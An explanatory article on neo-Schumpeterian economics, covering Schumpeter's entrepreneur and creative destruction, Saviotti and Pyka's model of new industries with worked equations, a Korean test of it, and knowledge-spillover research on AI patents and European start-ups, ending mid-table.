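# Neo-Schumpeterian economics and the emergence of AI industries

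## What is neo-Schumpeterian economics?

Neo-Schumpeterian economics is the study of how innovation changes the make-up of an economy: which products people can buy, which firms make them, and which industries exist. It takes its name from Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian economist who ended his career at Harvard. Much of the economics of his day dealt with how prices settle when resources, tastes and methods of production stay the same. Schumpeter wanted to know where new goods and methods come from and what happens to the old ones. He gave two accounts of this, about thirty years apart, and economists still use both.

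### The entrepreneur and the circular flow

The earlier account is in a book published in German in 1911 but dated 1912, as Kurz (2012) notes in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, so both dates are in use. Most English readers know it from the translation of a revised edition, *The Theory of Economic Development* (Schumpeter, 1934). It begins with an economy in which nothing new happens. A farmer grows about as much corn as last year, because long experience has taught him how much he can sell. The butcher's sales depend on what the tailor earns, the tailor's on what the shoemaker earns, and so on back to the butcher. Schumpeter called this the circular flow. Every good is sold, and each firm's receipts just cover its costs, including a wage for the owner's own work, so nobody makes a profit in the strict sense. Population and savings may grow slowly, but Schumpeter did not count that as development,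 which he illustrated by saying that adding mail coaches never produces a railway.

Development starts when somebody combines labour, land and materials in a new way. Schumpeter listed five such "new combinations": a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry, such as the making or breaking of a monopoly. For Schumpeter, an entrepreneur is whoever turns one of these ideas into a working business. This can include a salaried manager but usually excludes the owner of a long-established firm, and even a founder stops being an entrepreneur after settling down to run the business as other people run theirs. Newcomers introduce most new combinations. Stagecoach owners, for example, generally did not build the railways.

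According to Schumpeter, many people don't pursue opportunities to innovate because innovators have no past experience to calculate from, have to fight their own habits, and meet resistance from threatened producers, hesitant partners and customers who never asked for the new product. These difficulties are also why he separated innovation from invention. An invention is a new device or idea, while an innovation is the act of bringing something new into economic use. He considered inventions "economically irrelevant" until someone put them into practice, which he thought took different talents from inventing. Some innovations, such as finding a cheaper supplier overseas, need no invention.

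Profit comes from being early, and Schumpeter explained it with the power loom. Someone borrows from a bank and sets up looms in an industry that still weaves by hand, and each worker at a loom now makes six times as much cloth as a hand weaver. Suppose a hand weaver makes one piece a day. Write *p* for the price of a piece, *w* for a day's wage and *c* for the daily cost of a loom, and leave out the yarn. The surplus per loom per day is then

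6*p* − *w* − *c*

To use invented numbers, if *p* and *w* are both 1 and *c* is 2, the hand weaver's receipts just cover the wage, while the loom brings in 6 and costs 3, leaving a surplus of 3. That surplus attracts imitators, more cloth reaches the market, and the price falls. At *p* = 0.5 the surplus is gone, because six pieces bring in only what they cost to make. It may disappear sooner, since the new mills also bid up wages and the price of looms. Hand weavers can no longer cover their wage once the price drops below 1. The entrepreneur's profit is temporary, and the lasting gain goes to buyers, who get cloth at half the old price. A new circular flow begins at that price.

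### Large firms and the two regimes

Schumpeter gave his later account in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942. *Creative Destruction* (Schumpeter, 1950), which consists of two chapters from that book's third edition, describes an economic structure that changes from within, "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one". In this process of creative destruction, new products, methods and firms displace older ones. This gave him a different idea of competition. A neighbourhood shop can survive alongside a similar shop across the street, but department stores, chain stores and mail-order houses threaten its existence.

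Large companies have a much bigger part in this account. In the textbook case of perfect competition, many small firms take the market price as given and anyone can enter at once, so imitators would leave the innovator earning nothing. Patents, secrecy and long contracts hold imitators off for a while. Schumpeter compared such protections to the brakes that allow a car to travel faster, and he concluded that big business had become the "most powerful engine" of progress. He did not defend every cartel, and he granted that a system made up entirely of cartels might stop progress. Elsewhere in the same book, in a passage that Langlois (2026) quotes, he described innovation as "reduced to routine", a job for teams of trained specialists.

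Many economists think Schumpeter changed his mind, shifting from the heroic founder to the corporate laboratory. Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, argues that he did not. In the 1934 text, Schumpeter already predicted that entrepreneurs would matter less as more things became calculable, just as military commanders had come to matter less, and he used the same comparison in 1942. Langlois's argument is hard to rebut on the wording alone, though he agrees that the later book has far more about large corporations. He also thinks the prediction was wrong. Scientific knowledge can be explicit and systematic, but more of it does not remove a business's need to know particular customers and circumstances, which people mostly learn about by trial and error.

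Whoever is right about Schumpeter's opinions, the two books gave economists two useful descriptions of industries. In an entrepreneurial regime, or Mark I, new and small firms make most innovations and the ranking of innovators is unstable. In a routinized regime, or Mark II, large established firms make most innovations and the same firms remain the leading innovators. *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation* (Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo, 2000) traces the "Mark" labels to two 1982 books, one by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter and the other by Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz. It matches Mark I and Mark II to the names "entrepreneurial" and "routinized", which come from a 1984 article by Winter.

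Researchers can tell the regimes apart with patent records. Breschi and his co-authors used three measures from the European Patent Office:

- the share of patenting that belongs to the top four firms
- how far the ranking of patenting firms stays the same over time
- the share of applications from firms that are applying for the first time

High concentration, a stable ranking and few newcomers point to Mark II. A comparison of these measures with survey data on the technologies found that Mark II was more likely where opportunities to innovate were scarcer, innovators could protect their work from imitation, each advance built on the firm's previous ones, and the knowledge was close to basic science. The proposed explanation for the link with basic science is that, even though such science is often open to all, a firm needs absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and use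 outside knowledge, and established firms have had longer to build it.

The regime seems to depend more on the technology than on the country. Malerba and Orsenigo (1996), in *Schumpeterian patterns of innovation are technology-specific*, used patent data to compare technologies across countries and found that the same technology tended to show the same pattern in different countries. Patents are a rough measure of innovation, because some firms prefer secrecy and others don't bother to file. An industry can also change regimes over time, starting in Mark I, moving into Mark II as it matures, and returning to Mark I when a new technology makes the old firms' experience less valuable.

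### The revival and a modern definition

Few economists followed up Schumpeter's broader theory in the decades after the Second World War, but interest returned in the early 1980s. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter dropped the assumption that firms calculate perfectly and simulated industries in which firms follow routines, search for better ones and grow or shrink according to the results. Christopher Freeman, the first director of the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, studied how industrial research works in practice. In 1982, Giovanni Dosi wrote about technological paradigms, the shared knowledge and problem-solving methods that guide innovation in a field for a long period. How much this work owes to Schumpeter is disputed. *Schumpeter and the revival of evolutionary economics* (Fagerberg, 2003) discusses the criticism that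 its link to his own work is rather weak.

Hanusch and Pyka (2005), in their general statement *Principles of Neo-Schumpeterian Economics*, define the field as the study of how innovation transforms economies qualitatively. They count new organisations and institutions as innovation, as well as new technology, and they extend the theory to finance and the state.

One feature is qualitative change, meaning that new kinds of things appear in the economy, not only more of the existing ones. Another is uneven timing. Long stretches of smooth development alternate with periods of radical change, a pattern called "punctuated equilibria", a term borrowed from biology. The third is that patterns arise from feedback. An early success can bring in money, customers and skilled staff, which make the next success more likely. The result therefore has some order, even though nobody could have predicted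 which firm or product would come out ahead.

Hanusch and Pyka also divide the economy into three levels. On the micro level, entrepreneurs and firms learn, experiment and create novelty. On the meso level, industries rise and decline. On the macro level, the economy grows and countries compete. Standard theory often goes straight from the micro to the macro level by treating all firms as copies of one representative firm. Hanusch and Pyka think this leaves out the meso level, where most of the change happens. They give the long shift of employment into services as an example. Proportional growth of existing industries could never produce this shift, because it requires new industries to emerge and old ones to lose share.

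The contrast is clearest with the growth theory of Robert Solow, which Égert (2026), in *Spinning Jennies and Silicon*, treats as the start of the modern subject. In its simplest form,

*Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is productivity, meaning how much output the economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. In the long run, income per person keeps growing only if *A* does. But *Y* is a single lump of output, as if the economy made a fixed set of goods ever more efficiently. The arrival of the railway appears as a rise in *A*, and the end of the coaching trade doesn't appear at all. To be fair to Solow, this simplicity has a big practical advantage. Statistical offices publish estimates of output, capital and labour, while the number of really new things in an economy is much harder to count.

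### Two branches with one name

Two lines of research share Schumpeter's name, and they differ most in what they assume firms can know. The distinction between risk and uncertainty, which economists associate with Frank Knight, helps explain this difference. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a casino does at roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, they have no sound basis for the probabilities and may not even be able to list the outcomes. Someone who opens the first factory of its kind mostly faces Knightian uncertainty.

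The evolutionary branch grew out of the work of Nelson, Winter, Freeman and Dosi. Its economists model a population of differing firms that search, imitate, enter and exit under uncertainty, using limited foresight and rules of thumb. They do not assume an equilibrium, in which each firm's plan is the best reply to all the others, so they have to explain how any order in an industry arises. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* examines how fairly orderly industrial change can come out of "disequilibrium" behaviour.

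Schumpeterian growth models began with a 1992 paper by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Égert points out that Schumpeter had described creative destruction without formally modelling things such as how often innovations occur, and the 1992 paper supplied a formal model. In the model, firms invest in research to win a monopoly that lasts until the next innovator takes the market. They can't tell who will succeed or when, but they know the odds, and they correctly expect that somebody will eventually displace them. In the terms above, they face risk rather than Knightian uncertainty, and their research plans are in equilibrium.

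Economists who assume known odds and an equilibrium can work out what a research subsidy or a stronger patent should do to growth. But that assumption looks weakest for entirely new industries. An evolutionary model is closer to what people in new industries experience, though its results can depend on the particular rules of thumb the modeller chooses, which makes them harder to test.

The shared name also causes confusion, because some authors use "neo-Schumpeterian" for the growth models alone. Henrekson, Johansson and Karlsson (2022) do so in *To Be or Not to Be*, a review of more than 700 articles from 1990 onwards, selected with text mining and machine learning. They found that this literature leans heavily towards Schumpeter's 1942 framework, which they call "entrepreneurless". The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to Aghion and Howitt for "the theory of sustained growth through creative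 destruction", and to the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, places all three in the neoclassical mainstream, the tradition that Hanusch and Pyka set their own approach against.

### Where AI comes in

AI appears in this literature in three roles. It is a new industry, with firms that enter, compete for customers and sometimes fail. It is also an input that other industries buy. Economists ask whether this input is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further innovation in the industries that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named the idea in a 1992 working paper, and the usual examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. Finally, AI is a research tool, because it can do part of the work of finding the next innovation.

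A language model can play all of these roles at once. The company that sells it belongs to the new industry, a law firm that drafts contracts with it is using an input, and a laboratory that uses it to choose which molecules to test is using a research tool. Economists can study the industry through the entry and exit of firms, the input through productivity and employment figures, and the research tool through the rate of new discoveries. AI start-ups can boom, for instance, while the productivity of the firms that buy from them changes very little.

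## How does a new industry form, and why does growth depend on it?

Suppose an economy makes only food, clothing and coal, and 100 workers produce as much of these as people want to buy. Output per worker then doubles over a few decades. People have more to spend, but they can only use so much bread and coal, so demand rises by 20%. The three industries need 100 × 1.2 ÷ 2 = 60 workers, and the other 40 have no work. In a fixed set of industries, employment falls whenever output per worker grows faster than demand.

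The argument goes back to the Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti's *Structural Change and Economic Growth* (1981), which examines how an economy can keep full employment when technical progress is faster in some industries than in others. Pasinetti concluded that growth can't stay balanced in the long run unless new industries absorb the labour and capital that older ones release.

American job records fit this fairly well. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans at work in 2018 had a job title unknown in 1940. They also found that firms which first hired staff in 1978 or later held 42% of US payroll jobs by 1998. Neither figure counts new industries directly, because existing industries also produce new job titles and firms, as when an old hospital creates a new role or a new restaurant opens.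 The imbalance could also shrink if people worked shorter hours, or if old industries improved their products enough to keep customers spending.

Pasinetti's theory needs new industries but does not explain how they arise. Saviotti and Pyka (2004), in *Economic development by the creation of new sectors*, tried to explain this with a simulation from the evolutionary branch. They thought existing growth models were of limited help. Paul Romer's models add new kinds of capital goods, such as machines, but all of these are used to make a single final good. In Aghion and Howitt's models, the number of industries stays constant.

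Saviotti and Pyka put forward two hypotheses about variety, the number of distinct industries, products and activities in an economy:

- Growth in variety is necessary for long-term economic development.
- Growth in variety and productivity growth in existing industries are complementary.

The reasoning behind the word "necessary" is Pasinetti's. The complementarity arises because the research behind a new industry requires money and people, which come from older industries that can now produce the same amount with less. Saviotti and Pyka compare this to industrialisation, when rising productivity on farms freed the resources that factories needed.

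### The adjustment gap

An industry in the model is a group of firms that make different versions of one type of product, as car makers do. It begins when an entrepreneur turns a radical innovation into a business. At that moment the market is empty. People might want to fly, but no factory makes aeroplanes yet. Saviotti and Pyka call the shortfall the adjustment gap:

gap = possible demand − actual demand

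Possible demand is what people would buy if firms could supply it, and actual demand is what firms sell. As more firms enter, actual demand rises and the gap between the two narrows. Better and cheaper products raise possible demand, so the gap can also widen for a while. If computers had stayed as expensive and limited as they were in the early 1950s, few organisations would have bought one. Later improvements cut the price and added uses, which brought in new groups of buyers.

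The first entrepreneur in a new industry has a temporary monopoly, like the owner of the first power looms in Schumpeter's example. Imitators follow because much of the market is still unserved. Eventually potential demand stops growing, actual demand catches up with it, and the industry is saturated. Firms then have a reason to look for a new niche where they can again operate without competitors.

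### The equations

The main equation gives the change in the number of firms in an industry from one period to the next:

change in firms = *k*₁ × finance × gap − competition − mergers

Entry depends on finance multiplied by the gap. An empty market therefore draws nobody in if investors refuse to pay, and plentiful money draws nobody into a saturated industry. Competition and mergers take firms away. Each *k* is a constant, and these are the values Saviotti and Pyka used in their standard run:

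| Constant | What it controls | Standard value |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ | How strongly finance and the gap produce entry | 1 |
| *k*₃ | Investors' willingness to put capital into the industry | 0.01 |
| *k*₄ | Technological opportunity | 50 |
| *k*₅ | Rate of learning | 0.01 |
| *k*₆ | Weight on the industry's own firms in the competition formula | 100 |
| *k*₇ | Weight on all firms in the economy in the competition formula | 1 |
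| *k*₈ | Overall strength of competition | 1 |
| *k*₉ | Strength of mergers and acquisitions | 0.1 |

Finance equals *k*₃ times all the financial capital in the economy. A low *k*₃ can mean that a technology has poor prospects, or that investors don't know enough to judge it. Saviotti and Pyka expect investors to become more willing to invest as knowledge of the industry spreads.

Possible demand depends on search, which covers research and development and any other way in which firms look for better products and methods. The model simply sets the two equal:

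possible demand = search = 1 + *k*₄ [1 − exp(−*k*₅ × accumulated demand)]

Accumulated demand is everything the industry has sold so far. The term exp(−*x*) equals 1 when *x* is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as *x* grows. With the standard values, possible demand is 1 before the industry has sold anything. After 100 units of sales it is 1 + 50 × 0.632, or about 32.6. Another 100 units bring it only to 44.2, and it can never pass 51. Firms therefore learn more from early sales than from later ones. Sales also reinforce themselves, because they lead to search, which makes the product attractive to more people and leaves room for more sales.

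Competition is harder to put into a formula, because firms compete with other industries as well as their own. Trains, aircraft, buses and cars work in very different ways, but all of them can take someone to another city. Ideally the model would measure how similar every product is to every other one. Saviotti and Pyka replaced this with a formula that only needs numbers of firms:

competition = *k*₈ × *N* × *T* / (*k*₆ × *N* + *k*₇ × *T*)

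Here *N* is the number of firms in the industry and *T* the number in the whole economy. If an industry has 10 firms and there are no others, competition is 100 / 1,010, or about 0.10. If new industries bring the total to 30 firms while the old industry still has 10, competition in the old industry rises to 300 / 1,030, or about 0.29. The old industry then loses one firm to competition every three or four periods instead of every ten.

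With the standard values and 30 firms in the economy, however, competition is about 0.28 for an industry with 5 firms and about 0.30 for one with 20. Because *k*₆ is large, *N* nearly cancels out, leaving something close to *T* / 100. An extra rival in the same industry therefore hurts a firm hardly more than an extra firm anywhere else. This fits badly with the paper's claim that variety grows only if competition is more intense within industries than between them.

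The last term covers mergers:

mergers = *k*₉ × *N* × returns to adoption / gap

Returns to adoption are the advantages of being large or widely used, such as lower unit costs. Dividing by the gap makes mergers rare in an open market and frequent as the market nears saturation.

The standard values do not include total capital or the returns to adoption, so this example uses invented values of 0.1 for finance and 1 for the returns to adoption. At first, the industry has 10 firms that each sell about one unit per period, there are no other firms in the economy, and past sales are 100. The gap is 32.6 − 10 = 22.6. Entry adds 2.26 firms, competition removes 0.10 and mergers remove 0.04, so the industry gains about two firms. Much later, it might have 20 firms in an economy of 40, with a gap of 1. Entry now adds 0.1, while competition removes 0.39 and mergers remove 2, so the industry loses about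 two firms.

### What happens in the simulations

Saviotti and Pyka mostly ran the model with three industries. The first has no older rivals for a while and the last has no successor, so three is the smallest number that includes a normal industry between them.

In the standard run, the number of firms in each industry rises, peaks and then falls to a nearly constant level. It falls faster when the next industry appears. The model produces this life cycle without the changes in products and production methods that Steven Klepper and others use to explain why firms exit. An industry on its own would end up with a few large firms and weak competition. New industries maintain competitive pressure, and if they stopped appearing, the total number of firms in the economy would fall.

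They then changed some of the constants:

| What they raised | Values tried | New industries arrive | Size of the industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological opportunity (*k*₄) | Up to 40, 60 and 80 in the three industries | Earlier | More firms at the peak, higher demand |
| Rate of learning (*k*₅) | Up to 0.005, 0.025 and 0.05 in the three industries | Earlier | About the same |
| Efficiency of firms | From 0.05 to 0.25 in all industries | Earlier | Higher demand, fewer firms at the peak |

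In the search equation, opportunity determines how far an industry's possible demand can grow, and the learning rate determines how quickly sales raise it toward that limit. An industry with an opportunity of 80 and the ordinary learning rate of 0.01 has possible demand of about 51.6 after 100 units of sales. An industry with the ordinary opportunity of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05 has almost the same, about 50.7. But the first industry's possible demand can still grow to 81, while the second's has practically reached its limit of 51. Faster learning also hurts the oldest industry, which starts to lose firms sooner because its new rivals arrive sooner.

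Saviotti and Pyka admit that the results on opportunity are rather predictable from the equations, and treat them mainly as a sign that the model has no deep contradictions. The efficiency experiment is more relevant to their hypotheses. In it, efficient firms saturate their market sooner, the next industry starts sooner, and total demand grows faster. They call this considerable but not definitive support for the idea that variety and productivity growth are complementary. That seems generous, because the model starts a new industry whenever an old one is saturated. Anything that speeds up saturation will also make new industries start sooner, whether or not this is true of real economies.

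### An illustration with AI

Applying Saviotti and Pyka's model to AI can only be an illustration, because their paper is not about AI and they had no way to measure the model's constants for any real industry.

As a new product, AI would be an industry with its own technological opportunity, *k*₄, which depends on how many valuable uses of language models companies have yet to find. If *k*₄ is high, the industry can attract many firms and a lot of demand before it saturates. The models could spread fast at first even if *k*₄ is low.

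As a general tool, AI would change the constants of the industries that use it, and *k*₅ is the obvious candidate. A battery company that tests materials with AI may learn as much from ten customers as it once did from fifty. According to the model, new industries would then arrive earlier but be no larger. They would be larger only if AI also raised *k*₄, by making possible products that the company could not have developed at any speed. These cases are hard to tell apart early on, since the possible demand of the fast learner and the high-opportunity industry was nearly identical after 100 units of sales.

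Some uses of AI change neither constant. Esposito and Zhang contrast an established software firm, which uses AI to answer support tickets, with an entrepreneur, who uses it to build a new product. The firm already has customers and only needs to make its service cheaper. The entrepreneur gets a prototype quickly but still has to find buyers and show that the product is reliable. In Saviotti and Pyka's terms, answering support tickets with AI is a gain in efficiency, which saturates the old market faster. This leads to growth if a new industry is ready to employ the workers who are no longer needed, and otherwise just to Pasinetti's 40 idle workers.

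### How far to trust the model

The life cycle in the standard run is weak evidence for Saviotti and Pyka's mechanism, because they tried different constants until the results looked like known patterns, such as fast early growth and the concentration of mature industries in a few firms. The mechanism can produce these patterns, but another model with freely chosen constants might do equally well, so the match doesn't show that the mechanism produces them in reality.

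The timing of new industries is a more serious problem. The model assumes that each industry starts exactly when the previous one is saturated, which Saviotti and Pyka themselves call an oversimplification. Aircraft manufacturing, for example, began before the car market was saturated. It would matter more for growth if an old industry became saturated before anything was ready to replace it. Pasinetti worried about this situation, but the model rules it out by assumption.

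The model also has no separate term for failure. Firms exit through competition and mergers, and Saviotti and Pyka argue that a failure term would depend on the same conditions. This is reasonable for a mature industry, but firms in a young one often fail while the market still has plenty of room, because the product doesn't work or customers don't want it. The model can't represent that kind of failure, and every industry in the standard run succeeds.

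In Saviotti and Pyka's 2004 model, the modeller sets the level of technological opportunity, so the model explains when firms take up an innovation better than it explains where the innovation comes from. *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution* (Thurner, Klimek and Hanel, 2009) treats new goods as combinations of existing goods that can drive older ones out of the market. This produces long stable phases interrupted by massive restructuring, which is closer to creative destruction than Saviotti and Pyka's orderly sequence. *Bridging the short-term and long-term dynamics of economic structural change* (*Nature Communications*) assumes that economies mainly diversify into activities related to those they already have, so a country that makes engines would be more likely to start making aircraft than medicines. Saviotti and Pyka's model has no such links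 between old and new industries.

### Adding demand and wages

Saviotti and Pyka developed several versions of the model, called TEVECON. The 2004 version included little about customers. Saviotti and Pyka assumed that people would want the new products and could afford them, which is doubtful for most of history. *On the Co-Evolution of Innovation and Demand* (Saviotti and Pyka, 2012) cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm's figures for British working-class households, which spent about 90% of their income on food, clothing and housing throughout the nineteenth century. New consumer industries had few potential customers until that share fell, reaching about 60% by the 1950s.

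The 2012 version therefore has a demand equation for each product:

demand = preference × disposable income × quality × range / price

Disposable income here means what people have left after paying for what they already buy. Quality is how well the product serves its users, and range is how many different services its versions provide. Both improve with search, and search grows with accumulated demand, so the feedback from the 2004 model now works through people's budgets. Wages rise with the value of output per worker, and education improves workers' skills. Wages are a cost to firms and also the income workers use to buy new goods.

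In the simulations, people had to spend less on the first industry's products to afford the second's. They could buy later industries' products without such cuts because productivity gains and the wages paid by new industries had raised incomes enough. A moderate preference for new goods made income and employment grow faster, but a very strong preference slowed that growth because customers abandoned old industries that still employed many people.

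Saviotti and Pyka found that more new industries did not mean more income in the long run, which complicates the claim about variety. They compared an economy in which product quality stays almost constant with one in which it keeps improving. In the low-quality economy, industries saturate quickly, so new ones appear more often and employment grows faster, but wages stagnate. The high-quality economy creates new industries more slowly, and its income is lower at first but later overtakes the other's. Cars illustrate why. If car makers had only become more efficient, they would now build the Ford Model T with very little labour. They built better cars instead, and people kept spending money on them.

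This weakens Pasinetti's argument somewhat, because improvements within old industries can absorb part of the labour and spending that new industries would otherwise have to. Saviotti and Pyka conclude that full saturation is unlikely in any industry as long as new ones keep appearing. In *Innovation, structural change and demand evolution* (Saviotti and Pyka, 2017), they return to whether demand really saturates and whether continued development requires it to. They divide the population in that version into two classes with different education and wages, which lets them also examine how income distribution affects demand.

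The later versions did not solve the timing problem. According to the 2012 paper, jobs lost in old industries can be replaced only if the next innovations are available in time, which TEVECON assumes but nothing in a real economy guarantees.

Patriarca (2012) objected to the method in *Comments on the paper "On the Co-Evolution of Innovation and Demand"*. He wanted a mathematical study of the equations to go with the simulations, and more thought about the starting conditions, which can matter a great deal when early events shape later ones. He also noted that the long-run results look much like steady growth with regular cycles, even though Saviotti and Pyka present the absence of a general equilibrium as a main difference from standard models. In a reply printed with his comments, Saviotti and Pyka said that supply and demand balance within each industry but that an economy with changing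 industries can't have a general equilibrium. They also reported that small changes in the constants and starting values did not overturn the results. For some ranges of the constants, though, the simulated economy collapsed and could no longer create new industries or support its old ones. Continued growth in TEVECON therefore depends on the values the modeller picks.

### The test on Korea

South Korea is a natural place to look for evidence because it went from a mainly agricultural economy to an industrial one within a lifetime. In *Structural shift and increasing variety in Korea, 1960–2010*, Yeon, Pyka and Kim (2016) compared the model's claims with 11 input–output tables, which record what each industry sells to other industries and to final buyers. They sorted the economy into 29 broad industries and, for each year, kept the largest ones that together made up about 70% of total output.

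In 1960 six industries were enough to make up the top group, and agriculture, forestry and fishing alone produced 27% of output. By 1985 it took eleven, and by 1995 thirteen. In 2010 the largest were petroleum and chemicals (11.0% of output) and electronics (10.6%). Most industries that joined the top group stayed in it, although agriculture had dropped out by 1995. This gives some support to Saviotti and Pyka's assumption that old industries usually survive alongside new ones.

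Counting industries ignores how unequal they are, so Yeon and colleagues also used an entropy index:

*H* = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

where *p* is an industry's share of the top group's output. One industry that makes everything gives *H* = 0, and four equal industries give *H* = 2. The shares in the paper work out at about 2.4 for 1960, 3.4 for 1985 and 3.6 for 2010. Variety rose a lot in the first 25 years and then changed very little.

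Yeon and colleagues regard their hypotheses as confirmed, including the one that variety is necessary for long-term development, but the evidence is weaker than that. Korean output kept growing after 1985, when variety had almost stopped rising. The broad categories may hide some new variety, because televisions, phones and memory chips all count as electronics. They may also exaggerate the earlier rise. The 1960 table has no separate entry for eight of the 29 industries, including education, health care and public administration, and Yeon and colleagues filled such gaps with zeros, even though Korea had schools and hospitals at the time. By 1985 every industry had its own entry or could be separated from another, so better record-keeping may account for part of the increase in variety, although the growth of chemicals, metals and electronics was real.

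The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Variety rose most in what households bought, with education, health care and finance becoming more important from 1990, and people buy more kinds of things when they get richer. Yeon and colleagues treat this increase as a consequence of growth. In exports, which successive governments used to drive growth, variety tended to fall. They suspect that variety also rose within the broad export categories, but their data can't show it. The study covers one country and has no statistical test or comparison case, and Pyka helped to build the model it examines.

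It also can't test the model's mechanism. In Saviotti and Pyka's model, new industries begin when firms leave crowded markets to look for a niche. In the 1970s the Korean government chose six industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, and supported them with tax incentives and subsidies. All six already existed abroad, so Korean firms could enter them without a radical innovation and without waiting for their old markets to fill up.

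## How does scientific knowledge become new firms?

South Korean firms could learn from foreign ones, but the first firms in an industry have nobody to copy. Many start from research that nobody has yet turned into a product. American biotechnology companies, for example, grew up around universities after the discovery of recombinant DNA in 1973. Saviotti and Pyka's model leaves out this step from research to new firms.

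### Why knowledge is not a free public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A published theorem looks similar, since anyone can read it and a thousand firms can apply it at once. If all knowledge were like this, a discovery in Toronto would help a founder in Lisbon as much as a founder across the street from the laboratory.

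Hanusch and Pyka reject this view and describe knowledge as tacit, local and complex. Tacit knowledge is what people can do but can't fully write down. A machine-learning paper may describe the final model but leave out the failed training runs from which the researchers learned what to try next. Others mostly learn this by working alongside them, so the knowledge stays near the people who have it. Complexity adds to the difficulty. A company that makes surgical robots, for example, has to combine mechanics, image recognition and medicine.

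Reading a paper may therefore be free, but learning to use it takes years. Founders need this ability, called absorptive capacity, and build it through their own study and research. Hanusch and Pyka add that founders also need good connections to investors and scientists. Knowledge is still like a public good in that it doesn't run out when a second firm uses it, so people who didn't pay for research can benefit from it. Economists call this a knowledge spillover.

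### The knowledge spillover theory

Growth theory had long treated spillovers as a source of growth. Ács, Audretsch and colleagues, in *The Missing Link*, objected that it did not explain how or why they occur. Research on entrepreneurship had a different gap. According to Acs, Braunerhjelm and colleagues (2009), in *The knowledge spillover theory of entrepreneurship*, it took business opportunities as given, although growth theory implies that investment in knowledge creates them. Their theory connects the two:

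1. Universities and established firms do research for their own purposes and produce more knowledge than they use.
2. A "knowledge filter" keeps much of the rest off the market. The filter is the sum of all the barriers between a research result and a product, such as a university with no sales staff or a company that only funds projects close to its main business.
3. Nobody knows what the unused ideas are worth, so people disagree about them.
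4. Someone who thinks more highly of an idea than its owner does starts a firm, if the expected profit is better than the wage they would give up.
5. The new firm brings the idea into economic use, which is how the spillover contributes to growth.

Suppose an engineer at a car maker finds a way to inspect welds with a camera. Developing it would cost €1 million, and success would bring in €10 million. The engineer's manager puts the chance of success at 5%, which gives an expected return of €0.5 million, less than the cost. The engineer puts the chance at 20%, which gives an expected return of €2 million. The company drops the project, and the engineer has a reason to leave and try it alone.

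The numbers are invented, and in practice both people would face Knightian uncertainty, which is central to the theory. *Knowledge Spillover Entrepreneurship* (2007) draws on Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that knowledge-based economic activity is inherently more uncertain than other activity. If everyone agreed on the value of each idea, the company would keep the good ones and leave founders the bad ones.

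The theory implies that places with more new knowledge should have more start-ups, but that they should have fewer when established firms make better use of their own research, because less is left for new firms. A low number of start-ups can therefore mean either that a region leaves its knowledge unused or that its large firms use nearly all of it. Most tests compare regions, since knowledge tends to stay close to where people produce it, but Carlsson, Acs and colleagues examine the link between knowledge, entrepreneurship and growth over 150 years of American history.

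Economists disagree about whether firms learn more from neighbours in their own industry or in others. In the tradition of Alfred Marshall, Arrow and Paul Romer, knowledge spills over mainly within an industry, as when an engineer moves from one chip maker to another. Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities, thought the most useful ideas come from different industries nearby. Michael Porter agreed with Marshall about specialised regions and stressed competition between the firms in them. AI has benefited from both kinds of spillover. Its researchers learn from one another, and they also train neural networks on chips first developed for video games. If AI is a general-purpose technology, it should lead to new firms in many other industries.

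### AI knowledge and start-ups in European regions

*The Knowledge Spillover Theory of Entrepreneurship and Innovation (KSTE+I) Approach* (D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2024) uses data on 287 European regions from 2000 to 2020 to test whether regions with more AI knowledge get more innovative start-ups, and whether those start-ups appear only in industries close to AI.

They measured AI knowledge with patents. A search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network" produced 29,344 inventions from 1990 to 2019 with at least one inventor in Europe. Several patents on the same invention counted once, and inventors in different regions shared the credit. The search terms were broad, and also included "robot", "virtual reality" and "internet of things". Since old knowledge loses value, they discounted each region's stock every year:

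stock this year = last year's stock / 1.15 + this year's AI inventions

If a region has a stock of 10 and adds 3 inventions, its new stock is 10 / 1.15 + 3, or about 11.7. The stock was expressed per 100,000 people.

The outcome was the number of new firms that applied for a patent, in any field, in the year they were founded, which came to 19,655. This measure excludes ordinary new shops and restaurants, which have little to do with the theory, but also every software start-up that didn't apply for a patent that year. D'Alessandro and his co-authors then split the firms by whether their industry was "AI-related", meaning one of the ten whose organisations applied for the most AI patents. Those ten include electronics, machinery, programming and car making, but also wholesale trade, education and finance.

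Because the outcome is a count, they used a Poisson regression:

expected start-ups = exp(*β* × AI stock + controls + region effect + year effect)

The region effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a place, such as Munich's long history of engineering, and the year effect absorbs events that hit all regions at once, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient *β* therefore depends on how a region's start-ups change as its AI stock changes. The controls include wages, unemployment, population density and high-tech employment, all from the year before. These are the main results as percentage changes in the number of start-ups:

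| Change in local AI knowledge | AI-related industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| One more AI invention in the stock per 100,000 people | +1.0% | +1.0% (not significant) |
| One more neural-network invention per 100,000 people | +3.3% | +2.9% (not significant) |
| AI's share of all digital inventions up by one percentage point | +1.9% | +0.5% (not significant) |

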